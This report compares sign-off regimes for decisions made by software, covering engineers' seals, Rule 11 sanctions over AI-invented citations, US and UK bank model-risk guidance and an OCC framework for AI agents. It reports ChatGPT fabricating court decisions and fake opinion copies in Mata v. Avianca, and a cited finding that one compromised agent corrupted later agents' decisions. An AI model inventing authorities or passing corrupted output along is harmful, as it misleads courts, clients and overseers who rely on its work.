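# Who signs for decisions made by software: bank model guidance, medical device rules, aviation certification and quality standards

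## What a professional sign-off is, and what it covers when software did the work

A sign-off is a formal act by which a named person or body accepts responsibility for a product, a process or a single decision. Engineers stamp a seal on drawings before a contractor builds from them. Lawyers sign the papers they file with a court, and doctors sign prescriptions. Each of these acts falls under a sign-off regime, which is a body of law, guidance or standards that sets out when someone must sign, who may do so, on what evidence and with what consequences. Most such regimes developed around signers who did the work themselves or supervised the people who did. Software now does much of that work, and some of it acts without prior human approval.

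The hard cases involve software-initiated decisions, meaning decisions or actions that software starts and carries out without a person first choosing them. A fraud filter blocking a card payment is one example. A beam calculation is not, because an engineer picked the beam, ran the program and read the answer. AI agents make software-initiated decisions more common. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software, for example by placing orders or sending payments. If a manager tells an agent to keep a warehouse stocked, the agent may pick the supplier, quantity and day for an order that no person chose.

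### Answering, paying and watching

Being "responsible" for a decision can mean being accountable for it, being liable for it or overseeing it. Accountability means having to explain the decision to a court, a regulator or a licensing board, and facing discipline if the explanation fails. Liability means having to pay for the harm. Oversight means watching the process as it happens. In the stronger form of oversight, called a human in the loop, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. In the weaker form, called a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each action.

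In a one-engineer office, the same person usually answers for the work, pays if it fails and oversees it. In a larger firm, an employed engineer may seal the drawings, the firm or its insurer pays if the wall cracks, and an inspector watches the concrete being poured. US state licensing laws differ on how closely they tie answering for the work to paying for its failures. California's statute on engineers, as published by Public.Law, defines the phrase for the responsibility behind an engineer's seal as independent control and direction of the work, and adds that it "does not refer to the concept of financial liability". The Alabama Administrative Code includes "legal responsibility" for the work in its definition of the same phrase. Oversight is even less closely tied to responsibility. A night operator who watches a dashboard may be an excellent safeguard without having accepted responsibility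 for anything that appears on it.

### What a signature can cover

A signature on a product or design is given once, before use, and covers every later use within the conditions attached to it. A signature on an organisation's process, such as a certificate that a factory follows sound quality procedures, covers how the organisation works. The certifier checks procedures and samples of records, so one bad item does not by itself show that the certificate was wrong. A signature on a single decision, such as a prescription or a court motion, covers only that decision.

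What a signature covers matters a great deal when software makes the decisions. A program that makes a million decisions a day needs one signature if the signature covers its design, and a million if somebody must sign each decision. Signatures on designs and processes can therefore keep up with fast software, but nobody reviews each decision as it is made, and the signer can truthfully claim never to have seen the one that went wrong. Requiring a signature on each decision involves a person every time, but either the software must slow to the signer's pace or the signer will stop reading what they sign.

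### The engineer's seal

In the United States, states license professional engineers, who seal plans, specifications and reports with a personal stamp. Engineers may seal only work over which they have "responsible charge". The model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work, according to a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). NSPE interprets this to mean that the engineer must take part from conception to completion and make the engineering decisions personally or through people under the engineer's direction, so reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

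State rules specify how closely an engineer must supervise work before sealing it. The North Carolina licensing board, NCBELS (2024), forbids engineers to seal work that they did not directly control and personally supervise. According to a 2026 ethics course from NCDOT, the state's transportation department, this means the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work, use the authority to change or reject it both while it is under way and at the end, know its limits and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. An engineer who falls short may face a restricted area of practice, compulsory education or a new examination. As of November 2024, New Jersey also required engineers to keep records that can establish regular and effective supervision (*N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1*).

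All of this depends far more on what the engineer did than on who or what produced the draft. The North Carolina board moved further in that direction when it dropped the word "employee" from its rule, so the draft can now come from outside the engineer's own staff and, on a literal reading, from a program.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review gives opinions on professional ethics but does not make licensing law. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* considers an environmental engineer whose mentor had just retired and who used AI for two jobs for the same client. For the first, a report on a groundwater contaminant, the engineer gave the AI the client's information, guided the draft with a few prompts, cross-checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied wording, and sealed the result. For the second, a set of plans and specifications for groundwater infrastructure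 at the same site, the engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool and gave its output a cursory look. The client then found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

The board held that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, though it faulted the engineer for uploading confidential data without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans by sealing output the engineer had not controlled, although using the drafting tool was acceptable in itself. The board compared the software to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the task, question and understand the output, and accept it only if it meets the engineer's own standards. It found no duty to tell the client about the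 AI unless the contract required it, but favoured disclosure where AI plays a substantial part.

The board had taken this position on earlier software. About 35 years before, in Case 90-6, it allowed engineers to seal documents from computer-assisted drafting systems if the work was their own or done under their direction. In Case 98-3, it considered a CD-ROM whose seller promised that anyone could design a highway by pointing and clicking. It found that an engineer without relevant experience would be acting unethically by relying on the CD-ROM to offer design services.

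Still, the AI opinion is in tension with NSPE's definition. The definition rules out mere review after the fact, yet the check that made the report acceptable came after the software had written it. The engineer had watched the site for over a year and supplied the data, which may be why the check counted as more than mere review. The board did not need to decide whether an equally thorough check would have made the plans acceptable. If software comes to produce whole designs and engineers see only finished drawings, a strict reading of the definition would make many of their seals improper, however careful the final check.

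### The lawyer's signature

A lawyer who signs a court filing needs to be much less involved in drafting it. Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* gives the text of Rule 11, which governs papers in federal civil trials and has had its present form since 2007. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, or the party must sign personally if they have no lawyer. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission.

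Anyone who presents a paper to a court, whether by signing it, filing it or later arguing from it, certifies after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that it has no improper purpose, that existing law or a non-frivolous argument for changing the law supports its legal claims, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation, and that its denials have a basis. If the certification was wrong, the judge may impose a sanction no greater than needed to deter a repetition, and the law firm shares the responsibility except in unusual circumstances. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign without considering the significance of doing so.

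In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, records that on 22 June 2023 the two lawyers and their firm were jointly fined $5,000 and required to send letters to their client and to every judge falsely named on an opinion. Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith and punished the lawyers for standing by the false citations as well as for filing them. He also tied the problem to the wording of Rule 11, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

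Later courts extended the point to people who had not used the software. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one side of a patent case had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated authority. Only one had used ChatGPT, and the others did not know about it. Some belonged to a firm that did not allow AI in drafting briefs. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that the judge held that each signer had a "nondelegable duty" to make a reasonable inquiry before signing. The court fined four of the lawyers a total of $12,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026), and released the fifth from further sanctions.

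A lawyer can also be held responsible for a filing's errors without being fined. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules over AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar blog, describes an Oregon case in which the invented citations may have come from one of the clients. The court still held the lawyers responsible because they had taken no steps to verify the citations, and it struck the briefs without leave to refile.

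Some judges have considered whether using AI should require a separate certification. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that no generative AI had helped to prepare it or that a human had checked the AI's text. In many of the thirteen comments the court received, people argued that existing duties already covered the matter, and the court dropped the idea. In February 2026 it fined a lawyer $2,500 over a reply brief that only she had signed, which contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote for the court that "the same sanctions rules apply" to the new technology, relying on the appeals courts' own disciplinary rule and on the court's inherent power. Other courts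 have made the duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one state changed its court rules to require verification in filings that the authorities cited exist. It also cites a 2025 article that measured invented material in specialist legal research tools at rates of 17% to 33%, so at least at that time a signer could not safely trust a tool just because it was sold for legal research.

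### How well the signature works

By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases worldwide, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. These are decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few in which it did not confirm the use of AI. They are not all sanctions, and most do not concern lawyers. The legal software company Vaquill broke down the American entries as they stood on 12 October 2026:

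| American entries, 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All entries | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers involved | 587 |
| Lawyer entries with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Median sum, where a lawyer entry records one | $3,000 |
| Largest sum in a lawyer entry | $110,204 |

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, but their signatures offer much less assurance because they have no licence to lose and often no training in how to check a citation.

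A court can ask whoever signed a filing about a false citation in it. The consequences for that person range from a warning to a six-figure sum, and only about a fifth of the American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. The duty to sign did not at first stop the errors from multiplying. *Mata* received wide publicity in 2023, yet the American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 that year to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 that Vaquill counted. In February Elrod described the problem as getting worse. Worldwide, cases have since fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools largely explain the fall, and that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

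If that is right, most of the improvement came from the software and little from signers learning to check. The count may also miss more errors than it used to. Errors are now often false quotations from real cases, as Elrod pointed out, and these are harder to notice than invented cases. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain unchallenged mistakes.

### Where there is no document

Engineers and lawyers are responsible for their work however they produce it. This is possible because they sign a fixed document. They can read it before it takes effect and refuse to sign it, and others can later see who signed. Rule 11 covers papers presented to a court. It does not cover requests and responses in discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties, which has its own rules. The ethics code that NSPE applies to seals likewise concerns "plans or documents".

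Suppose a software agent at the law firm emails a settlement offer to the other side, or one at the groundwater site changes the rate of a pump. Either action could do more damage than a bad brief, but neither produces a court paper or a drawing, so neither Rule 11 nor the seal requires anyone to check the action and accept responsibility before it happens. If no other sign-off regime does either, nobody has to sign for that kind of decision. The people involved may still be liable under negligence or contract law, or answerable under the general duties of their profession.

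Whether real gaps are common depends on larger regimes than these, and those for bank models, medical software, aircraft and quality standards follow. Six questions make them comparable:

1. What brings software under the regime?
2. What does the signature cover: a product or design, an organisation's process, or one decision?
3. Who must sign?
4. On what evidence?
5. What happens when the software changes?
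6. What follows if the signature was wrong?

Software changes seldom raise a question about sign-off for engineers and lawyers, because each new drawing or brief needs its own signature. A lawyer who switches to a newer model has the same duty to check the next brief. The question is harder when one signature covers a design that stays in use for years while its maker keeps changing the software. Sign-off regimes for such designs need change control, meaning rules for what people must check and sign again when an approved system changes.

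## Bank models: validation, independent challenge and the 2026 exclusion of AI agents

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value bonds and work out how much capital to hold against losses. A bank may rely on one model for years and in millions of decisions, so US regulators have concentrated on who built the model, who checked it and who in the bank answers for its use. In April 2026 they loosened their expectations for models and excluded AI agents from them.

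### Who answered for a model before 2026

From 2011 until 17 April 2026, the main US text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017, and all three have now withdrawn it.

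The agencies defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A model can be incorrect because of a mistake in its theory, data or code, but a sound model can also be misused. If a bank builds a model of loan defaults from the records of salaried employees and then applies it to freelancers, the estimates may be badly off even if the arithmetic is flawless. The concern grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, notes that banks had relied on risk models that underestimated how strongly losses would move together under stress.

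The 2011 guidance divided the work, and the responsibility, among seven groups:

| Role | What the agencies expected until April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Bear ultimate responsibility; approve the bank's model policies, directly or through delegates, and review them every year |
| Senior management | Write the policies, assign competent staff, make sure that challenge happens, fix problems and report to the board |
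| Developers | Document the theory, data and tests behind the model |
| Model owner | Hold "ultimate accountability for model use and performance"; make sure the model has passed validation and approval |
| Risk-control staff | Manage the independent validation; restrict a model's use where necessary |
| Validators | Test the model without having a stake in whether it passes |
| Internal audit | Check that everyone else follows the policies, without repeating the validation |

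Each bank was also to keep an inventory of its models, with the names of the people responsible for developing and validating them.

The central principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies did not trust model users to provide it, because users seldom question a result that works in their favour. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, so validators needed some distance from the developers, enough technical skill to find flaws, and enough standing in the bank to have their findings acted on.

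An approval covered one model for a stated use. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to forbid the model or allow it only under tight constraints. The bank was also to review every model at least once a year and validate any material change before introducing it. Only approved people could change the code, and the bank had to log each change. Nobody signed for individual decisions, such as refusing a loan, but the agencies wanted banks to track how often staff overrode a model. A high rate often meant that the model needed rebuilding.

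None of this was formally binding. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, notes that repeated references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would follow if they departed from the guidance. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Another law firm's comparison, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), reports an industry view, supported by recent OCC comments, that practice had become more prescriptive than the agencies intended, especially at community banks.

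### The April 2026 guidance, step by step

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a much shorter text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. It is the current US guidance on bank models as of December 2026.

The agencies now define a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theories from statistics, economics or finance and turns data into numerical estimates. The word "complex" is new and they did not define it, so a bank with a two-variable regression has to decide for itself whether it has a model. The agencies also dropped "mathematical" from the list of theories. They excluded simple arithmetic, including in spreadsheets, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. In 2011 they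 had warned that home-made spreadsheets that produce estimates were particularly prone to model risk.

To decide how much attention a model needs, a bank first assesses its materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions, and the bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio affected. The bank has to judge the importance of the model's purpose, but a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk usually ranks above one that does neither. The bank then weighs the model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. If the bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may need only to identify the model, monitor it and watch for conditions that would increase its materiality.

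Validators still examine whether the design makes sense, compare outputs with what later happened, and monitor performance over time. Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but the agencies accept exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. A bank that uses an unvalidated model should pay more attention to its limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as a cap on use or closer monitoring. The new guidance drops the 2011 guidance's timelines for completing validation in such cases. It also sets no interval for repeating a validation and no longer says outright that material changes should be validated. Banks now consider the frequency and scope of changes, among other factors, when deciding how often to validate.

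The guidance still uses the term "effective challenge". Challengers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about a change. But the agencies now judge validation by the "rigor and effectiveness of the review" and put less weight on how the bank arranges its departments. Under that wording, a colleague of the developer could validate a model if the colleague is objective in practice. This is a sensible allowance for a small team, but an examiner will find objectivity harder to check than reporting lines, which are shown on an organisation chart.

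The agencies write that sound governance identifies the individual or individuals responsible for key activities from development to monitoring, so naming people remains good practice. However, the guidance no longer mentions the board of directors or the model owner, and it has dropped the idea that one identifiable person is ultimately accountable for how a model performs. It describes a model inventory as common industry practice and no longer lists names among the inventory's contents.

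Banks buy many of their models from vendors, and the same principles apply to these models even if the vendor refuses to share its code, data or methods. A bank should understand the model's design, data and performance, compare its outputs with the bank's own results, and document any customisation. It is no longer explicitly required to plan for the vendor withdrawing the model.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to a smaller bank that has many complex models or unusual lines of business. Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that the figure follows the OCC's boundary for community banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that came with the guidance, applies it to all community banks, subject to the guidance's own limitations. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk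 Management Guidance* (2026), however, says that the guidance generally does not apply to the models of banks with $30 billion or less in assets unless those banks have significant exposure to model risk.

### Footnote 3 and the limits of criticism

A footnote to the definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because, the agencies write, they "are novel and rapidly evolving". But the agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. The guidance still applies to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

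The middle sentence puts agents in the same position as spreadsheets and fixed rules. The bank should control them, but it decides how. The footnote does not require validation, a named owner or approval before first use. The guidance therefore leaves it to each bank's internal policy whether an executive must approve each agent.

The agencies also left "generative" and "agentic" undefined, which will cause trouble in borderline cases. For example, a language model might read an applicant's bank statements and pass an income figure to an ordinary credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the language model, even though a misread statement would give the credit model bad data. A careful validator of the credit model would want to test both.

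The guidance excludes AI agents, but it isn't binding for the models it covers either. The agencies state in its introduction that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners issue supervisory criticism when they find a weakness that they want a bank to correct. A bank that never validates its credit model therefore cannot receive such criticism just for departing from the guidance.

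Under footnote 1, the agencies may still act on violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. According to the FDIC's summary, non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism, a qualifier that is missing from the joint text. In practice, an examiner should not write that a bank failed to follow SR 26-2, but may write that it was unsafe for the bank to lend $2 billion using a model that nobody had checked.

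The reservation concerns model risk, and the guidance does not count an agent as a model. That probably makes little difference, because the power to act against unsafe practices comes from statute, and Sullivan & Cromwell read the exclusion as leaving generative and agentic tools under the risk management expectations that apply to banks in general. The practical loss is that an examiner or auditor can compare a bank's handling of a credit model with the agencies' written description of good validation and challenge, but the April guidance has no comparable description for agents.

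### A credit score, a payment rule and an agent

Take a large US bank that runs three systems, each of which makes software-initiated decisions.

A credit-scoring model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default within two years. The bank's software automatically refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds 8%. The score applies statistical theory to data and produces a number, so it counts as a model unless the bank can argue that it isn't complex enough. If the bank uses it for a large loan book, it is also highly material. Before launch, validators would check whether the method and data suit the people who will apply. Afterwards, they would compare forecasts with results. If the model predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 600 occur, the bank should consider recalibrating or rebuilding it. The people who approve such a model accept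 its general performance for that use, so they approve each refusal only indirectly, by approving the model. The OCC withdrew its separate 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models in April, so the general guidance now covers them.

The second system blocks every online transfer above $10,000. If a manager picked that round number, the system is deterministic software with no theory behind it, so it is not a model. The answer is less clear if analysts derived the threshold from a statistical study of past fraud, because the exclusion applies only where no such theory underlies the rule's "design or use". According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies told banks in 2021 that simple stand-alone tools that flag transactions on a single factor would not be models. The agencies withdrew that statement too, without replacing it, though the new definition suggests the same conclusion. The model guidance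 does not require anyone to have approved the rule, even though a blocked transfer can cause a customer to lose a house purchase.

The third system is an agent meant to keep a business customer's accounts above agreed minimum balances. It reads invoices, estimates the business's cash needs, and moves money between accounts. Footnote 3 excludes it. Even without the footnote it would fit the definition badly, since its main output is a transfer and the definition requires a quantitative estimate. It would have fit the 2011 definition badly too, because that definition allowed qualitative inputs only where the output was quantitative. For anything outside the old definition, the agencies asked, also in a footnote, for "a rigorous control process". So the 2026 exclusion may have removed less than it seems to. Still, some banks appear to have been stretching the old guidance to cover language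 models, since American Banker describes the resulting uncertainty as slowing careful deployment.

The guidance is harder to apply when the agent has several components. If the agent's cash forecast comes from a conventional statistical model, that model stays in scope. Using the forecast in an agent may also extend the model beyond its original application, and the agencies recommend that a bank consider further analysis before such an extension. A validator could then find the forecast accurate to within 2% and approve it, but nobody would have to examine what the agent does with the forecast, and it could still send money to the wrong account. The guidance also does not call for anyone to approve the agent again if the supplier replaces its language model.

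### The UK: a named senior manager

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, set out its expectations for managing model risk in *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement that took effect on 17 May 2024 and is still current. One of the statement's five principles is that the board should approve the bank's model risk policy and appoint "an accountable individual" to put a sound framework in place. The PRA's *Overview of the principles* adds that the bank should write this duty into the person's Statement of Responsibilities, the document that records what a senior manager answers for.

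The duty falls under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals accountable for defined parts of a financial firm's business. They do not have to do everything themselves, but according to PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far*, they must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to meet their responsibilities. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's reply to comments on the draft of SS1/23, reports that respondents agreed the head of risk was likely to be the right person for models. The PRA allowed banks to appoint more than one senior manager and to delegate duties, but those who delegate stay accountable for the overall framework.

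The British definition of a model is also wider. Several respondents noted that, unlike SR 11-7, it included methods with qualitative outputs. The PRA replied that it intended to cover recommendation systems and similar AI. Banks may also need to apply parts of the framework to complex deterministic systems that materially affect business decisions, and the PRA gave electronic trading and anti-money-laundering systems as examples. The credit score in the example above would be a model under both the British and American frameworks. The $10,000 rule would probably fall outside both, since it is hardly complex. The agent is more likely to fall under the British framework, because the principles apply "regardless of technology". But a bank could still dispute that, because a payment is neither an estimate nor a recommendation.

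The PRA identified a problem with model changes that is relevant to AI systems. A model that recalibrates itself may make many small adjustments, none of them material, that together alter its output without anyone having tested the result. The PRA expects banks to manage that risk. Some had objected that automatic retesting would take too much computing power for certain models.

SS1/23 covers only firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA expects other banks to manage the risks of their models as they would any other risk. It matters more for agents that the Senior Managers Regime does not depend on the definition of a model. If the agent in the example is not a model, a senior manager still answers for the business that uses it.

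UK regulators have repeatedly applied that reasoning to AI. In December 2025 Jessica Rusu of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, said the FCA would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing when banks deploy agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Parliament's Treasury Committee quoted another FCA official, David Geale, as saying individuals are "on the hook" for harm AI causes to consumers. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

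The Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance, followed in the summer. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the regime will stay as it is, with clarification likely on autonomous AI. According to Freshfields (2026), the review found the existing framework a strong foundation but expected it to come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) and reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. The FCA's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Firms must work out which of these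 activities need the regulator's authorisation.

The FCA has not made clear what a senior manager has to do to satisfy it. The lawyer David Rundle complained on 18 November that the regulator's recent findings on good practice in AI give little indication of what it expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). "Reasonable steps" is an easier standard to apply to a loan department than to software that might make thousands of transfers in a morning. The regime is also under revision. In October regulators proposed to significantly cut the number of roles that face enhanced checks (Bank of England, *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*, 2026).

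None of this requires a person to approve each payment. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. The British sign-off covers how a bank runs part of its business. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, no one in either country will have signed for that transfer, although the UK regulator will at least know who is responsible for that part of the business.

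### Why the agencies left agents out, and what critics answer

The US agencies gave one reason for the exclusion, that the technology is new and changing quickly. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, takes this to mean that the technology is advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. The argument has some merit, because much of validation assumes a stable method whose estimates people can compare with later events. An agent may reach the same goal by a different route each time, and a transfer contains no forecast to check. Instructions written in April 2026 for testing agents might have been out of date by the autumn. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

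But the novelty of agents affects how to test them much more than who should answer for them. A bank can name an owner, give somebody else the power to stop the system, and cap the amount of money it may move, even without a settled method of validation. The agencies could have kept those expectations for agents and left open how to test them.

American Banker's article accepts that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but similarly objects that they put nothing in its place. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and an independent validator. Agents often work in chains, where the output of one becomes the input of the next, so an error can pass through several systems before anyone notices, and no single owner clearly answers for the result. The article cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within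 four hours. The article does not describe the set-up, so the figure illustrates how errors can spread but is no guide to what would happen at a bank. It closes by asking whether a bank could name the human accountable for every agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

Whether a bank can name the person behind an agent is a good test, but the contrast with the old regime needs care. The April guidance also removed the model owner role for ordinary credit models, so a bank may soon be unable to name the person behind a credit score either.

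Other commentators think existing duties are enough to work with. Stanley argues that banks must still face the risks of generative and agentic AI without guidance, and *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can use tools they already have. Examiners do not seem to have taken the exclusion as a reason to ignore AI. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by June 2026 they had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations.

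How much they can do with the answers is in dispute. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September a group of attorneys general pressed Congress to move in the opposite direction from agencies that had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance. The agencies had promised in April to ask soon for public information on how banks use AI, including agents. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that footnote 3 leaves out.

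## How US bank examiners now assess AI agents

The OCC told its examiners how to assess AI agents less than seven months after the April guidance left agents out. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, contains a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in lending, payments, fraud detection, customer service and other everyday business. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, which the OCC takes from an executive order published on 2 October. The term means the technologies that a federal statute already called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

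In April the agencies said they left agents out because agents were new. In November the OCC again described the technology as new and fast-moving, but concluded that it should update its framework regularly. Regular updates are a reasonable answer to the worry that anything written about agents will soon be out of date.

### What the framework obliges a bank to do

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), a summary of the agency's releases, describes the framework as a resource that examiners may use alongside existing practices for models, governance, technology, compliance and operational risk. The framework sets no supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are to fit each examination to the materiality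 of the use and, at community banks, to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile.

Banks keep their existing duties. The OCC expects any activity, traditional or novel, to be safe, sound and lawful. As with the April guidance, an examiner may therefore object to a practice because it is unsafe, but not merely because it departs from the framework.

Banks will probably still read the OCC's framework closely. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the framework shows what examiners may consider. Banks have a good reason to list an agent's permissions if they know an examiner may ask for that list.

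### The six pillars

The OCC groups sixteen components of risk management under six pillars. Human control and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system or agent may carry out | Permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for the purpose | Risk classification |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
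| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical work goes on | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

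The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. Banks also do not need to set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk the board will accept) for AI. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the bank has had an operational failure in payments, much as if a clerk had made the mistake. This suggests that the person accountable for payments, if the bank has named one, is also accountable for the agent.

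### Ranking software by what it can do

The framework differs most from the April guidance in how it ranks systems. The April guidance applies to a system only if the bank establishes that it is a complex quantitative method that produces estimates, regardless of how much damage the system could do. The OCC now suggests that banks may classify AI by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Transfer of agency is roughly how much of the choosing and acting the bank has handed to the software.

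The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Suppose a bank's program moves whatever a business customer holds above $50,000 into a savings account every evening. If somebody mistypes the threshold as $5,000, the program could cut thousands of current accounts to $5,000 overnight, and the customers' wage payments would bounce in the morning. A language model that drafts memos is far more complicated, but a person has to act on the memo before anything happens to a customer.

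The evening program is not a model under the April guidance, because it applies no statistical, economic or financial theory and produces a transfer instead of an estimate. The guidance also excludes the drafting tool, because it is generative. A validator working only from that guidance has no reason to review either, but an examiner working from the November framework has reason to review the program closely and the drafting tool briefly.

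The change is smaller than it sounds for software that was already in scope. Under the April guidance, banks should already weigh how much business depends on a model and what the model is for. The OCC has added that a system's authority to act matters in its own right and that banks should not ignore a system because it is simple. Complexity is still a factor, since examiners are to apply the framework in proportion to the "nature, consequences, autonomy, and complexity" of each use.

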